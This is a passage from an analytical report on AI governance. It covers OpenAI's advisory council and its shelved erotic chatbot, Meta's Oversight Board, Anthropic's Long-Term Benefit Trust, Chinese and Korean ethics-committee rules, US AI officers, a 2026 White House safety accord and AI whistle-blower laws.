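Some employees could not see how the product fitted OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity, and one senior employee left over it, telling the Financial Times that "AI shouldn't replace your friends or your family". Some investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside". They had just seen the worldwide anger at xAI, whose chatbot Grok had produced fake sexual images of real people, including children, as AFP's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026) notes. According to The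 Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*, people inside OpenAI had even discussed scrapping the project.

### How much credit the council deserves

The council warned about two of the main problems, emotional dependence and access by minors, at least two months before OpenAI gave up on the erotic chatbot. OpenAI later said it wanted to study emotional dependence, and its age-checking software never reliably kept minors out. But employees had also worried about unhealthy attachment, and engineers could measure the software's errors without the council's help, so OpenAI may have dropped the chatbot without giving the council's advice much weight.

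The timing suggests that the advice alone was not enough. OpenAI heard a unanimous objection in January and kept working on the chatbot. It changed course only after the technical problems had persisted, investors had complained and management had decided to cut side projects. The Next Web suggests that the investors' objection may have been decisive. The end of Sora also supports a business explanation, since that app used a lot of computing power for the revenue it brought in. OpenAI might have dropped the erotic chatbot even if nobody had opposed it on ethical grounds.

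The council may have had more influence once its advice leaked. The Wall Street Journal reported the January warning in March, shortly before OpenAI shelved the plan. After that report, if the feature had harmed a child, the family's lawyers could have shown that OpenAI's own advisers had predicted the harm. OpenAI already faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to deaths, and had just told investors they were among the main risks to its business. A memorable warning in a national newspaper could have worried those investors more than it had worried managers in a private meeting.

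OpenAI's internal records from January to March could settle much of this. They might show that the company set stricter conditions for launch soon after the briefing, such as a lower error rate or limits on how affectionate the chatbot could be. The document that executives read before shelving the plan might cite the council, or only costs and investors. The investors could also say whether they knew about the warning before they objected. If they did, the council may have influenced OpenAI through them.

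A future disagreement might reveal even more about the council's influence. Suppose the age checks become nearly perfect, rivals earn billions from erotic chatbots, and investors want OpenAI to offer one too. That would resolve most of the council's concern about minors, but not its concern about dependence. If OpenAI still declined and cited dependence as its reason, there would be much stronger evidence that the council had influenced the decision.

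The case also shows a weakness in asking advisory boards whether companies follow their recommendations, as the research firm Gartner did. OpenAI's council recommended against the product and OpenAI did not release it, so the advice would count as followed in a survey, even if investors were the only reason for the decision.

### What the council has done since

OpenAI has not revived the plan. In September 2026, *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos*, an article in the Brazilian newspaper Crítica, reported that ChatGPT still restricted erotic requests and that OpenAI had set no launch date. There has been no sign of a launch since.

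The council has kept advising on less divisive projects, including Trusted Contact, which OpenAI launched in May. An adult user can name a friend or relative for ChatGPT to alert if the user seems to be in serious danger of self-harm. Software flags the conversation, trained staff review it, and the contact receives a short message without any of the user's words. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) credits the council along with more than 260 doctors and the American Psychological Association, so the council's contribution is again unclear. The announcement quotes De Choudhury, a council member who found the feature encouraging, whereas the public learned of the council's objection to erotica from a newspaper.

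By June, OpenAI's page about the council listed only six of the eight original members, omitting Johansen and Przybylski. OpenAI now employs Johansen as its head of mental health and well-being product policy. She can probably influence more decisions than she could as an occasional adviser, but she is no longer an outsider. Przybylski's profile in the Oxford Internet Institute's *Capturing the Digital Footprints of Video Game Play* says that he advised the council in 2025. It is therefore unclear whether all eight took part in the January warning. There is no public sign that Johansen or Przybylski left in protest.

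In August OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers and automatically moved users into it if its software classified them as under 18. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), this version should not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. These rules address the council's concerns for teenagers, though OpenAI credits unnamed "experts" and not the council. Minors whom the software misclassifies as adults don't get this protection automatically.

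The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the children's media group Common Sense Media, tested ChatGPT with more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated in October 2026, found that the teenage version refused explicit sexual role-play. But when testers openly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, the parents' accounts received no alerts. Council members had helped OpenAI word these alerts in a caring and respectful way, and could now ask OpenAI to show them how often the alerts arrive.

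## Outside bodies with formal power at Meta and Anthropic

Meta and Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, have each given outsiders some formal power, whereas OpenAI's council could only advise. Meta's Oversight Board can order the company to remove or restore a particular post. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can choose most of the company's directors.

### How the Oversight Board works

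Meta, then called Facebook, created the Oversight Board so that its own executives would not make the final decision on disputed posts. The board began taking cases in October 2020.

Meta funds the board through an irrevocable trust to keep its members independent. It put in $130 million in 2019 and committed another $150 million in 2022. The trust owns a separate company that employs the board's staff and pays its members. This is close to the indirect funding that Schuett and colleagues recommend, because Meta can't cut anyone's pay after an unwelcome ruling. But the money will eventually run out, and Meta will decide whether to provide more.

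Meta appointed the first trustees and picked the board's first four co-chairs, who then helped Meta choose the other members. The board now selects candidates, and the trustees formally appoint them. Members can serve up to three terms of three years each. The trustees can remove a member for breaking the code of conduct, but not for how they ruled on a post.

Someone who has lost an appeal within Meta can take the case to the board, and Meta can refer cases too. The board picks a small number, and its decision on each post is binding. Meta must carry it out within seven days unless doing so would break the law. The board can also recommend changes to Meta's policies, which Meta can reject but must respond to publicly within 60 days.

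### Two cases about fake images

In one case, an Instagram account that posted AI-made pictures of Indian women shared a nude image resembling an Indian public figure. A user reported it as pornography. Nobody at Meta reviewed the report within 48 hours, so the system closed it automatically. The user appealed, and the system closed the appeal automatically too. The user then took the case to the board. Meta decided that leaving the image up was a mistake, and deleted it, only after the board selected the case.

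In July 2024 the board ruled that Meta should have removed the image from the start. The board had asked why the image was not in Meta's database of banned images, which lets the company delete copies automatically, when a similar fake of an American public figure was. Meta replied that it had relied on media reports to find the American image. This worried the board, since most victims of such fakes never appear in the news. The board also asked Meta to reword its ban on "derogatory sexualized photoshop", a phrase few people would connect with AI.

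The board's optional recommendations can matter more than its binding rulings. Earlier in 2024 it considered a real video of President Biden, edited to make him appear to touch his adult granddaughter inappropriately. The board upheld Meta's decision to leave the video up, because Meta's rule on manipulated video covered only AI-made clips in which people seemed to say things they had not said. But it called the rule "incoherent" and recommended labeling a much wider range of altered material. Meta responded two months later by announcing that it would label far more AI-made video, audio and images across its platforms.

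### The board's record and its limits

In 2023 the board received about 400,000 appeals and published 53 decisions, or roughly one for every 7,500 appeals. It therefore can't correct most of Meta's mistakes, though a well-chosen case can expose a fault that affects many people.

In December 2025 the board reported that Meta had carried out about 75% of its more than 300 recommendations. That is a good record for optional advice, but the percentage counts a request to explain a rule more clearly the same as a request to change it. Meta can also make major changes without asking the board. In January 2025 it ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech. The board later criticised Meta for acting hastily and not showing that it had assessed the effects on human rights.

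The board's most important limit on AI is that it rules on content and has no say in whether Meta releases an AI system. It could order Meta to delete a fake nude, but not to withdraw the tool that made it. It also could not have vetoed the rules that let Meta's chatbots flirt with children. Those conversations were private, so there was usually no post to appeal against, and a child who enjoyed the attention might not have complained. Meta could have asked the board for advice on the rules, but it could have rejected that advice.

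### How Anthropic's trust chooses directors

A company's directors hire and can dismiss the chief executive. Shareholders normally elect the directors, and usually want the company to make money. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' interests against those of the people the company affects and against a stated purpose. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, this purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

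That duty leaves the directors a lot of freedom. Experts interviewed for ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) said the company has wide leeway in how it measures whether it is benefiting society. The choice of directors therefore matters a great deal, and the trust gives people with no financial stake in Anthropic a large part in it.

Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes the original plan for the trust to elect one of Anthropic's five directors, then two, and finally three, as time passed or the company raised more money. The board now has seven seats. The trust elects the directors for four of them and can remove those directors, using a special share that carries no right to profits.

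Anthropic became a publicly traded company on 19 November 2026. It now divides its votes among several groups.

| Group | What it can vote on |
|---|---|
| The trust | Four of the seven directors |
| The seven co-founders, through one special share | 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the other three directors |
| Investors with ordinary shares | The remaining 49.9% |
| Employees, through a special class of shares | A few limited matters |
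| Business partners such as Amazon and Google, through non-voting shares | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote |

Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the founders' special share follows the votes of ordinary shareholders if most of the founders can't agree. The founders' share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, while the trust's share has no expiry date.

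For one of the trust's four seats, a committee of directors can refuse the trust's choice and put the matter to a vote of employees, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by TechCrunch. The same applies if the trust tries to remove that director without alleging misconduct. The trust can therefore fill only three of the seven seats without risking a challenge, one short of a majority. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and one of its founders, sits on the nominating committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report.

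### The trustees and the changes of 2026

The trust is designed to have five trustees, who serve one-year terms. Existing trustees choose new ones "in consultation with Anthropic", as Anthropic put it when announcing one appointment. In late October 2026 there were four:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, who runs a think tank on national security
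- Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US central bank, who joined in July
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist, who joined in October

The fifth seat had belonged to Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge on California's supreme court. He became a trustee in January 2026 and left in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026). If trustees can expect senior jobs at the company, they have a reason to stay on good terms with its managers, although Cuéllar may have been independent while he was a trustee. Anthropic could remove this incentive by refusing to hire former trustees for several years after they leave.

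The trust chose new directors for Anthropic: Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Jay Kreps, a technology executive; and Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors. When Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined the board in 2026, Anthropic announced that the trust's appointees now made up a majority.

The trust's appointees lost that majority in May, when Kreps resigned, presumably because of a conflict of interest, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). His seat was still empty in late October. This left three directors chosen by the trust and three others: Daniela Amodei, her brother Dario, who is the chief executive, and Yasmin Razavi, an investor. Under the company's rules before the share sale, the chief executive could normally break a tie, so for at least five months the trust's appointees could not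 outvote the rest of the board. The trust still had the right to a majority and could have restored it by appointing someone.

### Who can change or overrule the trust

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, written while the details were secret, argued that shareholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. Anthropic had said in 2023 that very large majorities of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. It called these provisions failsafes for an experiment, and said the required majorities would grow as the trust's power grew.

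This is a reasonable defence of having some way to change the trust, since five trustees who choose their own successors could otherwise make terrible decisions indefinitely. But without knowing the size of the majorities required, the public could not judge whether the failsafes were too easy to use. As late as 22 October 2026, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, called the trust opaque and noted that its rules were undisclosed.

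Anthropic published the trust agreement four days later with its share-sale documents. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar quoted in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), called the arrangement one of the most interesting experiments in corporate governance, but also "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Stokel-Walker reports that impatient outside investors could not easily change the structure, because doing so would require substantial agreement among several parties.

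The founders are a more realistic threat to the trust's power. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that they can overrule the trust if employees support them, and that the trust will run Anthropic in practice only after enough founders have left. The founders may be the people most committed to safety, in which case their ability to overrule the trust protects the mission from poor trustees. But a check on management is weak if managers can escape it by winning over their staff, many of whom own shares.

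Outside shareholders would also struggle to enforce the trust agreement. An investor or group needs to hold at least 10% of a defined set of voting shares for a year and throughout the lawsuit, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026). Few investors could afford that at a company worth more than a trillion dollars. The company, the founders' group and the trustees can also enforce the agreement, but if the trustees and founders agreed to ignore a rule, there might be nobody else able to object.

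### What the trustees know, and what the public knows

The trustees don't work at Anthropic, so they depend on it for most of what they know about its models. Anthropic must notify them before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, according to loops. The directors they choose also see documents and question managers, and in October 2026 two of those directors, Narasimhan and Liddell, made up the board's safety and risk committee. But management prepares most of what directors read. A trustee would learn more from regular private meetings with the staff who test the models, or from an outside auditor who reported to the trust.

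Anthropic (2026) describes the trust as "providing a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI". There is little public evidence that the trust has used that check against management. No trustee has announced that the trust blocked a plan or removed a director for neglecting safety. As with the internal boards at Microsoft and IBM, outsiders can't tell whether the trust settles disagreements privately or gives way.

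Anthropic (2026) has started publishing an annual report on whether it is meeting its public purpose, and the first ends with a commentary from the trust. Future commentaries would be more informative if the trustees listed the decisions they questioned and how management responded. They could leave out technical secrets and still reveal whether they had ever asked for a delay.

The trustees' expertise is another concern. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body, but not an AI safety body. None of the four trustees in October had built a career in AI safety research. Bernanke's experience of a financial crisis may help him recognise when a company is taking reckless risks, but he would need someone to explain why a particular safety test was unconvincing. The trust may still work despite this gap, because trustees choose directors and don't have to test models themselves,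 but they need to know enough to choose directors who will ask for better tests.

### Who decides whether to release a model

Before each release, an Anthropic team examines whether the model could help cyberattackers. Under the company's safety policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final judgement on whether its risk assessments and release plans are adequate, according to Sharma. But if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that its model adds little to the risks other companies already create, both the board and the trust must approve the risk report.

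This gives the trust something close to a veto when a company might use its competitors' conduct as an excuse. But this power comes from a policy and applies only to that argument. If management argues that the model is safe on its own merits, the trust has to rely on the directors it has chosen.

Suppose that Anthropic plans to release a model in three weeks, and an employee believes its safeguards against helping to make a biological weapon are too weak, but the chief executive disagrees. The employee reaches Narasimhan or Liddell, who asks the full board to order a delay. If the board splits three to three and the old tie-break rule still applies, the chief executive wins. The trust could quickly appoint a seventh director, but it would have to find somebody suitable, explain the problem and hope they agreed, because directors don't take orders from whoever elected them. The trust could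 stop the release in time only if it had filled its seats months earlier with people willing to order a delay.

By contrast, the Oversight Board can give a clear order about one post without replacing anybody, but it usually acts after people have seen the post. Although that delay is tolerable for one offensive video, it would not be for a model that helps someone make a weapon, because withdrawing the model afterwards could not undo the attack.

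Power over who runs a company is broader, but using it can backfire. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023 because it had lost confidence in his honesty with directors. He returned four days later, after employees revolted and investors applied pressure, and most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not a concern about safety. Even so, a board that dismisses a popular chief executive over a dangerous product could face the same reversal.

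The power to delay a release can be easier to use than the power to remove a chief executive, because employees whose shares are worth millions may fight the removal but accept a month of extra tests. Stokel-Walker reports that OpenAI has since given its Safety and Security Committee explicit authority to halt a model's release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Anthropic could give its trust, or the board's safety committee, a similar power to delay any release for a limited time.

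The company would also have to afford the delay. Sharma suggests that directors ask the finance chief to work out the cost of a 90-day pause before they approve a launch. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, so one pause would probably not ruin it. But he also counts roughly $800 billion in commitments to pay for computing power, which would make managers reluctant to accept many pauses.

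### Why few companies have copied them

Meta has committed $280 million to the Oversight Board, which decides a few dozen cases a year and regularly criticises the company in public. No other social network joined the board in its first five years. A company can get much of the same advice from a council that costs far less and can't give orders.

A trust like Anthropic's costs little to run, but it requires shareholders to give up control. Investors generally dislike public benefit corporations because they shift power from shareholders to directors, according to ABC News. In a company that is already public, shareholders would have to vote to give up their right to choose most of the directors. Anthropic created its trust while it was still private, so anyone who bought shares later knew about the arrangement.

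Anthropic's founders also gave up less than it may seem, because they kept control of three board seats and of most other shareholder votes. Ordinary shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote, according to the company's filing, quoted by Lichtenberg. For now, the arrangement protects the founders from investors at least as much as it protects the public from the founders. Special voting shares alone can give other founders the same protection, as they do for Mark Zuckerberg at Meta, without letting outsiders choose most of the directors.

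## What laws and government agreements now require

Most of the officers and boards described so far exist because a company chose to have them, and several disappeared when the company changed its mind. Governments have begun to limit that choice. China requires some organisations to set up ethics committees, while South Korea only invites them to. The US government requires its own agencies to have AI officers and has collected promises from six AI companies. Some governments have also passed laws to protect employees who report dangers.

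### China's compulsory committees

China's general rules on research ethics took effect in December 2023. They require an organisation working in AI, medicine or the life sciences to set up an ethics committee if its research touches "sensitive" areas, according to *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025), a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The duty covers companies as well as universities and hospitals. But the rules don't define "sensitive", so a company can try to avoid the duty by deciding that its own work isn't sensitive.

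The committee must have at least seven members, including technical experts, people with a background in ethics and law, both men and women, and people from outside the organisation. The organisation must give the committee staff, an office and money, and let it work independently, but the rules do not stop the organisation from choosing members it expects to be agreeable.

At least five members must attend a meeting, and two-thirds of those present must support any decision. Starting a project without approval breaks the rules, so three sceptics at a meeting of seven can block it. A decision to suspend a running project would presumably also need two-thirds, so the same rule would then protect the project.

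In 2025 the Chinese government drafted extra rules for AI. Ten government bodies adopted the final version on 20 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *China*, and it took effect when they issued it on 3 April. The rules' article on committees refers back to the 2023 rules, which require an ethics committee only for sensitive work. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*, which includes an unofficial translation, interprets the new rules more broadly, as requiring a committee at every company developing AI. An organisation without a suitable committee can send its projects to an outside "service centre" for review.

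The project leader applies to the committee with a description of the algorithms, data sources and expected users. The application must also assess the ethical risks and include an emergency plan. The committee considers whether the benefits justify the risks, what the team has done to prevent discrimination, and whether users can control the system and understand how it works. It also checks privacy and whether the records would let someone trace a failure to its cause. It normally has 30 days to approve the project, require changes or refuse. An applicant who disagrees has three working days to appeal, but only to the same committee.

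The committee generally must review the project again within a year and can suspend or end it, which an advisory ethics officer could not do.

Three kinds of AI project need a second review by experts whom the government selects:

- systems that combine people and machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health;
- systems that can influence public opinion or mobilise people;
- highly autonomous decision-making systems where safety or health is at risk.

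The experts check the committee's decision, and nobody who sat on the committee can take part. Under a large exception, a project can skip this step if it already needs a government registration or licence that covers ethics, as some generative AI and recommendation systems may.

CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, a translation of China's 2025 draft, describes the ethics committees' task as confirming that AI doesn't endanger lives or undermine "the Communist Party-led social order". The second condition serves the government's own interests. A committee might stop a chatbot that manipulates lonely people, and the same rule might make it stop an app that helps people organise a protest. Chinese committees have more legal power over a company than almost any Western ethics board, but they are poorly placed to object to what the state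 wants.

### Compliance in China

The best evidence on compliance is discouraging. *创新主体科技伦理治理能力建设* ("Building innovators' capacity to govern the ethics of science and technology"; Xia, Wang and Ge, 2026) reports a survey of 313 institutions conducted between May and July 2024, about half a year after the general rules took effect. Only 17 of the 89 companies had an ethics committee, and 13 of those committees had fewer than the required seven members. All 53 medical institutions and 87% of the universities had a committee.

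The survey doesn't show how many companies broke the law, because some of the 89 may have done no sensitive research. It also predates the AI rules and sampled institutions that had worked on national biomedical projects, so AI companies could be better or worse. But biomedical researchers are used to ethics review, so software companies were probably not far ahead of them in 2024.

The companies gave much more favorable answers when the questions were less specific. All but five said they assessed the risks of their projects, but that claim is harder to check than a committee's membership.

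The legal scholar Zhao Jingwu (2025) complains in *人工智能科技伦理审查制度的体系化建构* ("Building a systematic ethics review for AI") that Chinese ethics review is often a formality. He attributes this to confusion about what the review is for, which leaves its scope, standards and procedures vague. He would make review committees compulsory only for sensitive research, and have authorities use their findings alongside safety assessments when deciding how to treat a project.

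China's 2026 rules list what a committee should consider. In May the government announced a pilot programme to work out how review should operate in practice, starting in provinces that already host national AI innovation zones, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026). The government probably knows that many organisations aren't ready, since it needs a pilot after making the rules binding.

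### South Korea's optional committees

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, allows companies, universities and research institutes to set up private AI ethics committees but does not require them to.

A committee can check whether the organisation follows the national AI ethics principles, investigate risks to safety and human rights, and supervise how researchers work. It can also train staff and write guidelines for its field. The organisation decides how the committee operates, but the members can't all be of one sex, and they must include somebody able to judge social and ethical questions and somebody from outside the organisation.

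The Act gives these committees no power to stop a product, and a company faces no penalty for having no committee or ignoring the one it has. The Act fines companies only for breaching other duties, such as telling users that they are dealing with AI. The provision may still help an employee who wants a committee with an outside member, because they can cite the law's recommendation as well as their own, but it can't help much if the chief executive refuses.

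### AI officers in US government agencies

In April 2025, the White House budget office's memo M-25-21 gave US federal agencies 60 days to name a chief AI officer. Each of the 24 largest agencies also had to convene an AI governance board, chaired by its deputy head, that includes officials responsible for areas such as technology, law, budgets and privacy.

These officers are supposed to speed up the use of AI. The White House called them "change agents and AI advocates" when it published the memo. But they also help enforce the memo's safeguards for "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a main basis for decisions that seriously affect people's rights or safety. An agency that wants to use software to help decide who gets disability benefits, for example, has to test it in advance, assess its likely effects, train the people who use it and give applicants a way to appeal. The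 memo gave agencies until April 2026 to put these safeguards in place or stop using the systems.

The chief AI officer can waive a safeguard, but must give written reasons, report the waiver to the budget office and publish a summary. This power creates the same conflict of interest that a company's chief AI officer can have, though the written reasons make it less dangerous because a journalist or a member of Congress can ask about them.

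President Biden's budget office created the officers' posts in a 2024 memo. President Trump's budget office replaced that memo but kept the posts. A later president could abolish them with another memo. The rules don't cover national security systems, so they wouldn't apply to the military's use of Google's models on classified networks.

### The White House accord

The US government has asked much less of AI companies. On 29 September 2026 the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's AI business signed a two-page accord with President Trump on "super intelligence", his administration's new term for AI. As Mascellino (2026) explains in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it describes four layers of control for the most advanced models:

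1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and makes sure they don't break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that somebody fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

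The accord created no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

The agreement had no deadlines either until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. They agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They also "will aim" to have the directors' committee meet by then to review compliance, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company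 could meet the December deadline by hiring an auditor who doesn't examine a model until the summer.

The accord's greatest weakness as ethics oversight is that its controls cover only weapons, hacking and models that escape from their developers. An auditor checking them would have no reason to read Meta's rules on romantic conversations with children, or to notice that a hospital's software gives sick Black patients low scores.

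The accord could still matter within its subject. Shane Jones had to write a letter to bring Microsoft's image generator to its directors' attention. Under the accord, the people who check a model's safety would routinely report to directors. OpenAI and Anthropic already have directors' committees for safety, so this part would require little change from them, but the outside auditor could tell those committees things that management hadn't. That will depend on what each company lets the auditor see, which none of the published deadlines covers.

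### Who protects the whistle-blower

None of the accord's four layers protects an employee who tells the auditor something the company would rather hide. The disputes at OpenAI made this gap obvious, and two laws and a bill in Congress address parts of it.

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or started training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The European Union's general whistle-blower directive, which member states turn into national law, has also covered breaches of the EU's AI Act since 2 August 2026. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced in May 2025, would apply across the United States.

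| | California's SB 53 | EU directive, applied to the AI Act | Bill in Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Workers of all kinds, including contractors, trainees, job applicants and former staff | Employees and independent contractors |
| What they may report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | A breach of the AI Act | A breach of federal law involving AI, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger |
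| To whom | The state attorney general, federal authorities, a manager, or a colleague who can investigate | The employer or an authority; the public in some cases | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress or a manager |
| Banned retaliation | Any retaliation for such a report, and any contract or policy that prevents one | Dismissal, demotion, lower pay, bad appraisals, blacklisting and other harm, including threats | Dismissal, demotion, suspension, threats, blacklisting and harassment |
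| Internal channel | Compulsory for developers with revenue above $500 million | Compulsory for employers with 50 or more workers | None required |

SB 53 defines a "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a specified kind, such as an attack with a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control.

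Its rules on internal channels are more demanding than the EU's. A large developer must let covered employees report anonymously and send them monthly updates on the investigation. It must also share the reports with its officers and directors every quarter, but withhold each report from anyone accused in it. The EU directive requires the employer to acknowledge a report within seven days and give the employee feedback within three months of the acknowledgment.

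EU law is more permissive about going public. A worker can go public after reporting to an authority and getting no proper response, normally within three months. They can go public immediately if they reasonably believe that there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public, or that the authority would fail to act or expose them to retaliation.

China's two sets of rules are vaguer, and neither bans retaliation. The 2023 rules entitle anyone to report a violation to the organisation concerned or to the authorities, and the 2026 rules call for proper channels for such reports.

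### One employee, three sets of rules

Imagine that Lena works for a large AI company in San Francisco, where she tests whether new models could help someone make a biological weapon. The latest one gives her detailed help with a step that usually stops amateurs. Her manager leaves the result out of the company's public safety report, and the launch is in two weeks.

SB 53 clearly covers Lena, because assessing this kind of risk is her job. She can use the company's anonymous channel, but the first monthly update might come after the launch, and the directors might not see her report for three months. The law also lets her go straight to the attorney general, which may be better. If the company then fires her, she can sue. Once she shows that her report contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway. But SB 53 does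 not protect her if she sends the result to a journalist or a private safety group, even one that knows far more about biology than the attorney general's staff.

Lena's colleague Tom works in marketing and sees the missing result in an early draft. SB 53's whistle-blower protection doesn't cover him because he isn't responsible for safety. California's general whistle-blower law would protect him if he told the government or a superior about something he reasonably believed broke the law. The omission may qualify, since SB 53 forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk. To be safe, he would have to complain that the report was illegal, although his concern is that the model is dangerous.

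If they both worked in the company's Dublin office, the EU rules would protect Tom as well as Lena, even if he were a contractor. Either could write to the company, to an Irish authority or to the EU's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models and has an online tool for anonymous reports. They would need reasonable grounds to think the company was breaking the AI Act. That shouldn't be hard here, because the Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks. With two weeks left, they might also be entitled to go to the press, but that would be risky because a court could later decide that the danger was not imminent or obvious enough.

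The bill in Congress would help most with dangers that break no law, because Lena could tell a senator's office that the company was ignoring a substantial danger without identifying a broken rule. If the company retaliated, she would complain to the Department of Labor, and could go to a federal court if the department took more than 180 days. She still couldn't go to the press. The model would have been on sale for months before the department or the court decided, so unless the senator acted quickly, the bill would do more for her career than for public safety.

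Now suppose Lena were worried about a chatbot that flirts with teenagers. SB 53 would be almost useless to her, because however much harm the chatbot did, it wouldn't be a catastrophe as the law describes it. Under the EU rules, she might argue that the chatbot broke the AI Act's ban on exploiting people's age in ways that cause serious harm, but that case would be harder to make than one about the hidden test result. Most of the problems that ethics staff deal with are smaller and more common than the disasters California's law is designed for.

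It is too early to measure whether these laws work. California's attorney general must publish an anonymised summary of reports each year, starting in 2027. The EU's protection for people who report breaches of the AI Act is only four months old. A low number of reports would be hard to interpret, since it could mean companies are behaving well or their employees are afraid to report.

### Standing or paperwork

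The best argument for a legal duty is that it protects reviewers from the company they review. Microsoft and Meta closed ethics teams in reorganisations, and no law prevented it. A Chinese company can't lawfully abolish its committee and continue sensitive research, and the authorities can penalise anyone who obstructs a review. Even a timid committee member has more standing than an adviser, because the project team needs the committee's approval and can't just stop consulting it.

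A legal duty can also fix mundane administrative failures. SB 53 requires monthly updates, which Jones would have been glad to receive when he was reporting problems to Microsoft.

The counterargument is that companies obey the part of a rule that an inspector can check. An inspector can confirm that there are seven members and an annual report, but can't easily tell whether anyone at the meeting asked a difficult question. Such compliance would produce the empty formality that Zhao complains about.

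The Chinese survey fits this argument less well than it may seem. Companies complying only for show would at least have named seven committee members, and most of those with a committee hadn't. The simpler explanation is that the rules were new and nobody had enforced them yet. The medical institutions, which have reviewed research on patients for much longer, all had committees. That shows a duty can, given time, get organisations to create committees, but not that the committees are any good.

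A duty is harder to reduce to a formality when it gives a particular person or committee a power they can use against the company's wishes, such as Lena's right to go to the attorney general or a Chinese committee's ability to withhold approval. Duties that only require a company to have a team, hire an auditor or hold a meeting are easy to satisfy on paper, and most of what the six American companies have promised so far is of this kind.

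Regulators could make it easier to spot ethics committees that exist in name only by asking for results as well as membership lists. Chinese organisations already have to send the government an annual report on their committee's work. If the government published how many projects each committee had refused, changed or suspended, outsiders could see which committees had never intervened.

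## What ethics staff report and what similar offices show

A charter or law can give an ethics officer formal powers, but colleagues may still ignore the officer's advice. Researchers have interviewed hundreds of people who do this work about what happens in practice. There is little direct evidence on whether ethics officers and boards reduce harm, so the best evidence is indirect and comes from older offices that do similar work in data protection, banking and employment.

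### Three interview studies

In *Owning Ethics*, Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) studied "ethics owners", the people responsible for ethics across a technology company. They interviewed 17 people, nearly all with some such responsibility, at well-known companies with more than 1,000 employees and a large presence in California, and drew on their own fieldwork in the industry. Most interviewees said their jobs existed because of outside criticism. They had to answer it in companies where people trusted clever engineers to handle any problem, expected a technical fix and ruled out anything that would hurt the company in the market. Ethics therefore tended to become a checklist or a piece of software, which could give the impression that somebody had "done" it. One interviewee said that ethics never makes a company money but "can save you a lot of money".

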